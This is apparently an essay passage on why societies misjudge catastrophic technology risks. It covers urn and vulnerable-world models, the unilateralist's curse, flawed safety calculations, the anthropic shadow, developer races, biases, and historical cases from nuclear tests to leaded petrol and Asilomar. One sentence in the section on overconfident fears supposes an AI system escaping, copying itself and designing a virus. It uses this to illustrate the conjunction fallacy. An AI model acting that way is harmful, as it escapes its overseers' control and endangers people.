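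A sceptic can answer that this result comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption, that every possible share of black balls is equally likely. No finite run of harmless inventions could refute Bostrom's hypothesis, since the next ball might always be black. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. But he also writes that we have "just been lucky" so far, which presupposes a substantial chance of drawing a black ball. The urn also makes inventions look more separate than they are because, as Bostrom acknowledges, a later protective technology can close a vulnerability that an earlier one opened.

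The laws of nature are the same everywhere, so a hidden physical danger of Type 0 could take any civilisation by surprise. The other types depend on politics and motives. For example, a species with a single government and no malicious members would have little to fear from nuclear weapons that were easy to make.

#### A model meant for any civilisation

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), the physician John Sotos tried to show that something like Type 1 threatens everyone. He supposes that *E* independent actors can each end their civilisation and that each does so with probability *P* in any year. The chance of surviving *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Half of such civilisations are gone after about 0.7/(*EP*) years, and their mean lifetime is below 1/(*EP*).

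For Earth, he estimated *E* at about 180,000, the number of people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median survival time would be about 39 years. At one in a billion, it would be about 3,900 years. He expects biotechnology to arise everywhere because evolution requires a process that copies information, every such process makes errors, and intelligent beings will want to cure the diseases those errors cause.

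The model's weak point is its estimate of *E*. Publishing five papers on genetics takes far less ability than building and releasing an organism that ends civilisation, and Sotos notes that good defences would lower the number. His model also doesn't require anyone to miscalculate, since a civilisation might know its *E* and *P* and accept the danger for the sake of the medicine.

### When anyone can go ahead

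Sotos counts people who might want to destroy civilisation, or might do so through folly or accident. A group of unbiased people who all want what is best for everyone can also go wrong. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine several actors who can each launch a project alone. Each estimates the project's value, and the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. If the project is in fact harmful, most of the actors will probably see that, but a single one who wrongly thinks it beneficial can still launch it.

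If each of *n* independent actors has probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that somebody launches it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 20 actors each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging a technology, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Similarly, in an auction for an oil field, the bidder who most overestimates its value tends to win and then lose money on it.

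This is the clearest way a society can err systematically when its members don't. The actor who goes ahead makes a forecast error, and also ignores a sound warning if the other nineteen explained the danger beforehand.

This result assumes that the actors judge independently. Suppose instead that the 20 actors form four blocs of five, and that everyone in a bloc has the same information and reaches the same verdict. There are then only four separate chances of error, and the probability of a mistaken launch falls to 19%. If all 20 think alike, it is 5%. But actors who think alike also gain nothing from consulting one another, because they all make the same mistakes.

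The decision rule matters even more. If two of the 20 have to approve, the probability of a mistaken launch falls from 64% to 26%. If a majority has to approve, and their errors really are independent, it is about one in two billion. Giving every member a veto makes a mistaken launch rarer still, but if each member has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, there is a 64% chance that somebody blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of treaties that take effect only when every signatory ratifies them.

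If any country can deploy a dangerous technology on its own, but a treaty against it needs every country's agreement, then a single overoptimistic country can both deploy the technology and block the treaty.

#### Would sensible people fall for it?

Each actor in the basic model trusts their own estimate. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* examines what happens if they also consider what the others' decisions imply about that estimate. Suppose I am one of several scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper, and I think it would do good. My decision matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others must all think it harmful, so I have probably missed something and should not publish.

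This reasoning is self-defeating if everyone follows it, because everyone then stays silent whatever they believe, and I learn nothing from their silence. The solution is to publish only some of the time. In the post's example, 15 scientists each have a 75% chance of judging the paper correctly, and good and harmful papers are equally likely. A scientist who likes the paper should then publish with about 15% probability. The table gives the chances of error under this rule and two others, assuming the scientists judge independently.

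| How the 15 scientists decide | Chance that a harmful paper appears | Chance that a good paper never appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each follows their own judgement | 99% | Almost zero |
| Each allows for the curse and publishes only sometimes | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Careful reasoning greatly reduces the unilateralist's curse but doesn't remove it, and voting works much better. Bostrom and colleagues accept that rational actors would allow for the curse, but doubt that many people can do the necessary calculation.

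*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, also from LessWrong, raises another objection, based on history. It lists people who did good by defying those around them, including the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold such people back, so a general rule of deference would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might not have improved history overall. They reply that the curse may have usefully offset excessive deference, and that this excess has shrunk in science since the Enlightenment. Past benefits are also a poor guide to technologies that can do irreversible harm, because a hundred successful dissenters wouldn't compensate for one who ended civilisation.

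The mathematics would apply to any beings who judge separately, make mistakes and can act alone. It would not apply to a civilisation with a single decision-maker. On the figures above, such a civilisation would go wrong 5% of the time, but it would have nobody to correct its mistakes.

### When the safety calculation is wrong

A single careful decision-maker would probably ask experts to calculate the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such calculations are least trustworthy when they give the most comforting answers. If an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. The chance we want also has to cover the possibility that it isn't:

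*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Here *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the statement that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1%. The second half of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The report's figure hardly affects the total, because it is ten thousand times smaller.

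One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues describe three ways an argument can fail. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity. The model may leave something out, as when the designers of a 1954 hydrogen bomb overlooked a reaction that more than doubled its power. Or someone may make an arithmetic mistake.

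Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. An influential safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would cause a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Europe. No human argument is reliable enough to justify so low an overall probability.

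This mechanism makes forecasts err in a predictable direction. When an estimate is close to zero, almost any mistake in it means that the true risk is higher. When an estimate is close to 100%, almost any mistake means that the true risk is lower, so someone who thinks they have proved that a technology is certain to kill everyone should also become less sure. Correcting for possible mistakes hardly matters in the middle of the range. Ord and colleagues give the example of a risk that rises from 10% to 10.001%.

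Critics can attack the least certain number in the formula, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A flaw in a physicist's proof that a collider is safe doesn't make the collider likely to destroy the Earth, just as a flaw in an engineer's proof doesn't make a bridge likely to fall. Anyone who puts that chance at 1% therefore needs a reason. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to choose, but think it bold to choose a very low one without a supporting argument. They also answer the worry that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. Since there is no plausible way for the pencil to cause a catastrophe, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out.

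The remedy is to find further arguments that don't rely on the first. One safety study of the Large Hadron Collider first argued that tiny black holes would evaporate. It then argued that if they didn't, they would also be unable to shed their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario requires. Finally, it argued that if both points were wrong, cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that we can still see.

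Any civilisation whose experts make mistakes can misjudge a technology's risks. Such mistakes matter most when experts have declared a technology almost perfectly safe, which they haven't done for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". Those probabilities may be wrong, but an unnoticed error could as easily make them too high as too low.

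### What survivors can't see

A society can misjudge a catastrophic risk by treating its own survival as evidence of safety. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and both are still here. But Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that even if such collisions did destroy planets, everyone able to look would find that their own planet had survived. Ord and colleagues report that an American collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed this gap in its safety case. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

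In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called the general problem the "anthropic shadow". Survivors never find a fatal catastrophe in their own past, however common such catastrophes are. If they estimate the danger by counting past cases, they will always underestimate it.

Suppose some planets never have a disaster that kills everyone, while others face a 10% chance of one each century. After ten centuries, 35% of the dangerous planets still have inhabitants, and their history books look exactly like those on the safe planets. So it seems the inhabitants can't tell from their history which kind of planet they live on.

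The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Counting survivors illustrates the objection. If the two kinds of planet were equally common at the start, there are now 35 inhabited dangerous planets for every 100 inhabited safe ones. Someone on an inhabited planet should therefore be about 74% confident that it is safe. A clean record is evidence of safety, because people are more likely to be alive to read it if their planet is safe.

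Defenders of the anthropic shadow can respond that people can't learn anything from their own existence, since they could never have observed their nonexistence. The dispute therefore depends on how to reason about being an observer. The self-indication assumption, which led Olson and Ord to pessimism about our future, supports the optimistic side here, because more people in our position live on safe planets.

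Even if the anthropic shadow is real, it hides only disasters that kill the observers or prevent them from evolving. Ord and colleagues suggest comparing a risk estimate with the record of smaller, more common disasters. For example, a planet at risk of being sterilised by an asteroid should also have craters from many smaller impacts.

Observation selection would affect every civilisation in the universe, whatever its psychology. But it adds little to Garrett's argument, because it distorts what people infer from a long record of survival, and nobody has a long record of living with superintelligent AI. At most, it weakens the reassurance we can take from the many earlier inventions that did not destroy us.

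### Races between developers

All the mechanisms so far, except some of Bostrom's vulnerabilities, involve a misjudgment, but competition can lead to disaster even when everyone judges correctly. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have done if calculations had shown a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and settling the matter would have taken another ten years. They would have wanted the world to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler wouldn't, and might have tested the bomb for that reason.

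An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives work. Two developers are building the same powerful system. Each can rush, which gives its system a 10% chance of killing everyone, or test for another year, which cuts the chance to 2%. If only one rushes, it finishes first. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. Each developer values finishing first at 100, living in a world where the rival finished first at 20, and extinction at 0. The table gives one developer's average result for each combination of choices.

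| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You test | 58.8 | 18 |
| You rush | 90 | 54 |

You do better by rushing whatever your rival does, and your rival reasons the same way. So both developers rush and get 54 each, when they could have had 58.8 each by being careful, and everyone else faces a 10% chance of extinction instead of 2%. Neither developer has made a forecasting error. Better forecasts wouldn't help much, because you would gain by rushing past a careful rival at any risk of extinction below about 41%.

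The outcome depends heavily on how much each developer minds losing. If living in the rival's world were worth 95 instead of 20, testing would be the better choice as long as the rival also tested. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a more general model in which each team can trade safety for speed and the first to finish wins. Hostility between teams can raise the danger, and so can additional teams, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a clear reason to cut corners, while one that doesn't know its position may already be comfortably ahead.

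In these models, the race is a single event between parties who can't make binding promises. Real states and companies can negotiate, inspect one another and punish cheating. Bostrom himself partly credits treaties and other non-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. A developer with a long lead also has time to test. Racing therefore makes disaster more likely under particular conditions, and a civilisation with one developer, or with rivals who trusted each other, could avoid racing. But racing requires no human failing beyond wanting to win, so we should expect it wherever separate groups compete for a large prize.

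### Human biases about large risks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, collected another set of explanations in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). He asked what well-known experiments on judgement imply about how people assess disasters that could kill billions.

People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so extinction feels unlikely. People also respond poorly to scale. In one experiment, researchers asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If concern about disasters works the same way, people may worry hardly more about one that kills everyone than about one that kills everyone in a single city.

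Liking a technology also distorts judgement of it. When experimenters told people that nuclear power had large benefits, they rated its risks lower, although the experimenters had told them nothing about risk. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. An enthusiast who hears about a new benefit of AI might therefore come to think it safer, and hearing about a new danger might lead someone to think it less useful.

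These biases can produce forecast errors. They also help explain why people ignore warnings, since a person may accept a sound prediction and feel no urgency about it. But most of the evidence comes from individuals who answered quick questions with little at stake. We can't infer a society's errors directly from their answers, because governments and insurers can use statistics, specialists and formal reviews to correct for individual biases. They don't always do so, and committees have biases of their own.

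This proposal also applies least well to other civilisations, because another species could have quite different habits of mind. One part might still apply, because natural selection can't produce a fear of extinction the way it produces a fear of snakes. Animals can inherit a fear of snakes from ancestors that survived encounters with them, but an extinct species leaves no descendants to inherit a fear of extinction. Evolved beings elsewhere would therefore have to reason their way to that fear, as some humans have.

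### Fears that run too high

Several of the same habits also make people too afraid. If memorable examples make a danger seem common, people will overestimate how common vivid dangers are. In one of the experiments Yudkowsky describes, people thought that homicide killed more Americans than suicide, when suicide killed about twice as many. If a technology features in many disaster films, as AI does, people could underestimate its danger because they lack real examples or overestimate it because they have seen many fictional ones, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

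Detail can also make a prediction more convincing while making it less likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension was. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario couldn't happen without the suspension. A story in which an AI system escapes, copies itself and designs a virus may persuade people for the same reason, because each step makes the story easier to picture even though all of them have to happen.

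Decision-makers also neglect benefits that never arrive. Suppose a regulator approves a drug that kills ten patients through a rare side effect. Newspapers will print their names. If the regulator delays a drug that would have saved a thousand people, nobody can identify them, and their families don't know they have anything to complain about. The regulator may understand both numbers and still prefer delay, because only the ten deaths could end a career, so divided interest here works against the technology. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that failing to innovate can be irresponsible too.

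Very large stakes can make almost any precaution look worthwhile, so anyone could block an invention by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks someone into handing over a wallet by promising an enormous reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that warnings of very large disasters deserve a hearing on relatively little evidence. It replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities are large. That answers the charge that people worry about AI only because the stakes are infinite, but it doesn't establish that the claimed probabilities are right, and the availability of frightening stories gives some reason to check them.

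Any civilisation could neglect forgone benefits, because no one can observe what a banned invention would have done. Excessive fear is usually easier to reverse than excessive confidence, since a society that bans a useful technology can permit it later, although this comes too late for those who died in the meantime. The exception, in Bostrom's view, is a permanent halt to all technological development, which would forgo so much that it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

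## Were past technologies misjudged, or were warnings ignored?

A society could plausibly misjudge a technology, but whether societies have done so is a historical question. When a technology does harm, we can ask whether anyone predicted it, what the people in charge did about the warning, and whether they stood to suffer themselves. The answers often point to more than one kind of failure.

### Two calculations about nuclear weapons

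In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

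A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. In a 1946 Los Alamos report known as LA-602, the Manhattan Project physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller used this principle to examine whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Colleagues had done earlier versions of the calculation before the first bomb test in 1945. LA-602 compares the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to very hot air with the energy that fast-moving electrons would radiate away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without keeping the air hot.

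Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch, and that all the energy released would stay nearby. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. The three still called for more work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

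They were right. The largest bomb tested since was over 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and the atmosphere didn't ignite. That doesn't prove their method was good, since nobody would have survived to criticise a wrong answer. But the warning wasn't ignored, because people who could have stopped the project took it seriously and checked it.

Eight years later, physicists at the same laboratory badly miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) The actual yield was 15 megatons, between two and three times the prediction.

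The designers misjudged how lithium would behave in the explosion. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Tritium decays and is awkward to store, so the designers combined the deuterium with lithium, which would produce tritium as the bomb exploded. Lithium has two natural forms. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses with the deuterium. Lithium-6 made up 40% of the lithium in the bomb. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron also breaks up lithium-7, into helium, tritium and another neutron, so the bomb made much more tritium than they had allowed for.

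This was a forecast error, and comparing it with LA-602 suggests how to guard against such errors. The Bravo designers estimated the most likely yield, which left no protection against a reaction they had dismissed. LA-602 examined whether the worst case was possible and made pessimistic assumptions, so most errors in those assumptions would have overstated the danger. An error as large as Bravo's would have wiped out LA-602's safety margin of 1.6, so the margin was reassuring only because the assumptions behind it were so pessimistic.

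Bravo's fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Popular Mechanics' *How a U.S. Bomb Test Became a Nuclear Disaster* (2026) describes how it contaminated Rongelap Atoll and exposed its residents to dangerous levels of radiation. Interests were also divided, since American officials wanted the weapon and chose the site, while the islanders bore much of the risk. An accurate forecast of the yield might have led to an evacuation, but it wouldn't have given the islanders a say. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

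### Leaded petrol and CFCs

The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped to invent both leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases later used in fridges and spray cans. Each invention solved a real problem but did harm around the world. Doctors recognised the danger of leaded petrol almost immediately, whereas nobody recognised the danger of CFCs for over 40 years.

#### Leaded petrol

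In 1921 Midgley's team at General Motors found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stops "knock", a fault in which fuel burns at the wrong moment and damages the engine. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, although people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey.

The US Surgeon General called a one-day conference on leaded petrol in May 1925. Critics there included the physician Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson. Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. A government committee then examined drivers and garage workers for a few months. It found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further research, and sales resumed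 in 1926.

For decades, until the 1970s, the industry had a virtual monopoly on that research, according to David Gee's chapter in the second "Late lessons" volume, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*. The industry claimed that "normal" levels of lead in people's blood were natural and therefore safe. But if everyone breathes exhaust fumes, a typical level of lead may be far above a natural one. Clair Patterson, an expert on lead, told the US Congress in 1966 that public health agencies violated their duties when they worked with industries to decide whether the public was in danger.

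The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, about 50 years after the conference, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in 2021. Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead from petrol, or 2.6 points per person. The United Nations Environment Programme says that ending its use worldwide prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Both figures are uncertain because they rely on statistical links between lead and later harm, but the harm would be very large even if they were several times too high.

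Leaded petrol is mainly a case of an ignored warning, partly because the companies selling it made the profits while other people's children breathed the fumes. In 1925, critics feared recognisable poisoning, and nobody had shown that small amounts of lead could lower a child's intelligence, so an official could honestly have doubted that a ban was necessary. That doubt is a poor excuse for the next four decades, when regulators left most of the research to the companies selling the product.

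#### CFCs

Midgley's team developed CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, because they hardly react with anything, but for the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere broke them down. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms. It then gives up the oxygen and can react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. Ozone protects us by absorbing ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

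Until 1974 the approval of CFCs was a pure forecast error. As in Bostrom's Type 0 scenario, even perfectly coordinated and well-meaning governments would have approved them. After the warning in 1974, the question is how quickly people acted on it. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977, several years before most of Europe did anything similar. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 13 years after the warning. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) includes a forecast of some thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years, as children grew up under a thinner ozone layer.

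Governments did delay acting on CFCs, but for about a quarter as long as the United States took to start removing lead from petrol. One likely reason is that fewer people had a stake in continuing to use CFCs. Manufacturers could sell substitutes, and damage to the ozone layer would also affect the people in charge.

### What the "Late lessons" volumes found

The EU's European Environment Agency has published two large collections of such histories. The first, from 2001, has 14 case studies, including asbestos, CFCs and mad cow disease. The editors chose well-known hazards that scientists understood well enough for governments' handling of them to be judged. They asked each author to identify the first credible warning, describe what the authorities did, and estimate the costs. All 14 are "false negatives", cases in which people treated something as harmless until evidence of harm emerged.

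All 14 therefore had early warnings, but we can learn little from that, because the editors looked for warnings and even arranged the chapters by the date of the first one. They also chose authors who were closely involved in their subjects. Joe Farman, for example, who helped discover the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that the authors have strong views. Their expertise is valuable, but someone who has spent a career fighting a hazard may see the early evidence as clearer than it looked at the time.

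The delay over asbestos was especially long. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its sharp dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected asbestos to cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years.

Yet the preface to the same volume lists asbestos, alongside CFCs, as a hazard that took us by surprise. This makes sense because Deane recognised that the dust damaged lungs but didn't predict mesothelioma, the cancer that later killed so many people. Acting on her warning would still have prevented many of those cancers, because less dust would have meant fewer cases of both diseases. The same is true of leaded petrol. A warning can justify a precaution even if it doesn't mention the harm that proves to be the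 worst.

The second volume appeared in 2013. Its editors chose the topics with help from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) says they wanted to add long-known hazards, such as lead and tobacco smoke, and newer concerns, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. Gee counts 34 case studies across the two volumes and says that five describe precautionary action, including France's ban on tributyltin, an ingredient of ships' paint that harms sea snails. We can't conclude that people wrongly ignored warnings in the other 29, because some of those technologies might turn out to be harmless.

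Authorities sometimes acted promptly once the evidence was strong. They quickly regulated three chemicals after only four to seven cases of very rare cancers, or of lowered sperm counts among workers. These responses came too late for the first victims, but they show that decades of delay aren't inevitable.

The agency's director wrote in the 2001 preface that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. In the second volume, Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode found that in virtually every case companies thought it profitable to carry on. This suggests that divided interest lies behind many ignored warnings. But interests can also affect what people know, because researchers can't warn about dangers they aren't funded to look for. Gee reports that the EU spent only about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information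 technology on investigating possible hazards.

### How many alarms were false?

We can learn nothing about mistaken warnings from a collection of correct warnings that were ignored. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but none of the suggestions was sound enough to include. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner), in the second volume, was an attempt to fill this gap. It builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

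Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the danger didn't exist. They relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, and on individual studies only if there was no review. The totals for each verdict are as follows.

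| Verdict | Cases | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | There was both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised the alarm but authorities took no action | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Definition of risk too narrow | 7 | Critics dismissed one danger but overlooked others | Nuclear power |
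| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Reducing one danger could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Authorities acted, and the danger they feared wasn't real | Swine flu in 1976 |

One of the false alarms concerned saccharin, an artificial sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. In another, American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before. In the third, the United States was long reluctant to permit food irradiation, which kills bacteria.

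The false alarm over swine flu did the most harm. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at an army camp in New Jersey, killing one. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated. The pandemic never arrived, but by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people.

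The decision to vaccinate may have been reasonable even though the forecast was wrong. The 1957 pandemic cost the United States about $7 billion, and Ford's programme had a budget of $135 million. A vaccine that prevented all of a similar loss would have been worth buying if the probability of a pandemic was above about 2%. Lawsuits and other expenses later raised the cost to well over $200 million, which would put the threshold at roughly 3%. But one scientific adviser suggested a cheaper hedge, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer. The committee never properly discussed this, although a few members dismissed it during a break because they thought distribution would take too long.

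Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them shouldn't prevent precaution. They classed four of 88 cases as false alarms, which is less than 5%, but that share depends heavily on how they classified the cases. Among the 32 cases they judged either real or false, one in eight was false. If half of the 32 undecided cases turned out to be false alarms and the other half real, the share would rise to 31%.

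In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the underlying study had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, he said it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true and some statistical associations as proof of cause. If he is right, the study's method could explain why so few false alarms turned up. Hansen and Tickner accept that such judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

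Hansen and Tickner's definition of a regulatory false alarm also excludes some harmful false alarms. A small study in 1998 suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might cause autism. Large studies found no link, but many parents responded to the alarm and vaccination rates in Britain fell. Hansen and Tickner don't count this case because no government restricted the vaccine.

Even a real danger can provoke an excessive response. They classify acid rain as a real danger because it damaged some sensitive forests in the eastern United States, although most forests there showed no known harm. Someone who accepts that classification could still think the restrictions cost too much.

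Finally, the 88 cases are examples chosen by people complaining about overregulation, not a sample of regulations, and most came from a few books. If we accept the verdicts, the review shows that these critics often chose weak examples, but we can't use it to estimate how often governments overreact.

### Recombinant DNA, famine and nuclear power

None of the four false alarms was about a technology that spread across a whole economy. The fear of genetic engineering in the 1970s comes closer. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers around the world to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined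 from different organisms).

In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. They agreed that most of it could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules for the researchers it funded, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

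The feared epidemic never happened. Later experiments found that the weakened bacteria survived poorly in the gut, and that DNA from a tumour virus was much less infectious inside bacteria than as part of the virus. The authorities began to relax the rules within a few years. By 1978 scientists had used bacteria to make human insulin, and American regulators approved it in 1982.

The scientists had overestimated the danger of ordinary laboratory work, the opposite of the error Garrett expects. But they had chosen precautions that they could easily loosen as they learned more, so the error did relatively little harm. We can't tell whether the precautions prevented an accident. The meeting did less to settle questions about deliberate misuse and the ethics of altering human genes, which its organisers largely set aside. Most of the people writing the rules were scientists who wanted to continue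 the research, so their interests were not quite the same as the public's.

Paul Ehrlich, an American biologist, made a more confident prediction and a much larger error. In *The Population Bomb* (1968) he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines that decade, including those in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, killed a few million people in total, and the world's death rate fell. Ehrlich was especially pessimistic about India, but new varieties of wheat and more fertiliser helped raise its wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

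Ehrlich underestimated what farming technology could do. Indian farmers were already planting the new wheat when his book came out, so it is hard to credit his warning with preventing the disaster, as warnings sometimes do. He had also said that it was too late for any programme to prevent mass starvation. In 2009 he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, still defended it and said that it had been too optimistic about the future. They may yet be right about some long-term environmental damage, but the forecast about the 1970s was wrong.

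Such exaggerated fears also did harm. Many people besides Ehrlich believed that population growth would bring disaster, and this belief helped justify India's 1976 sterilisation campaign, in which officials sterilised millions of people, many under pressure.

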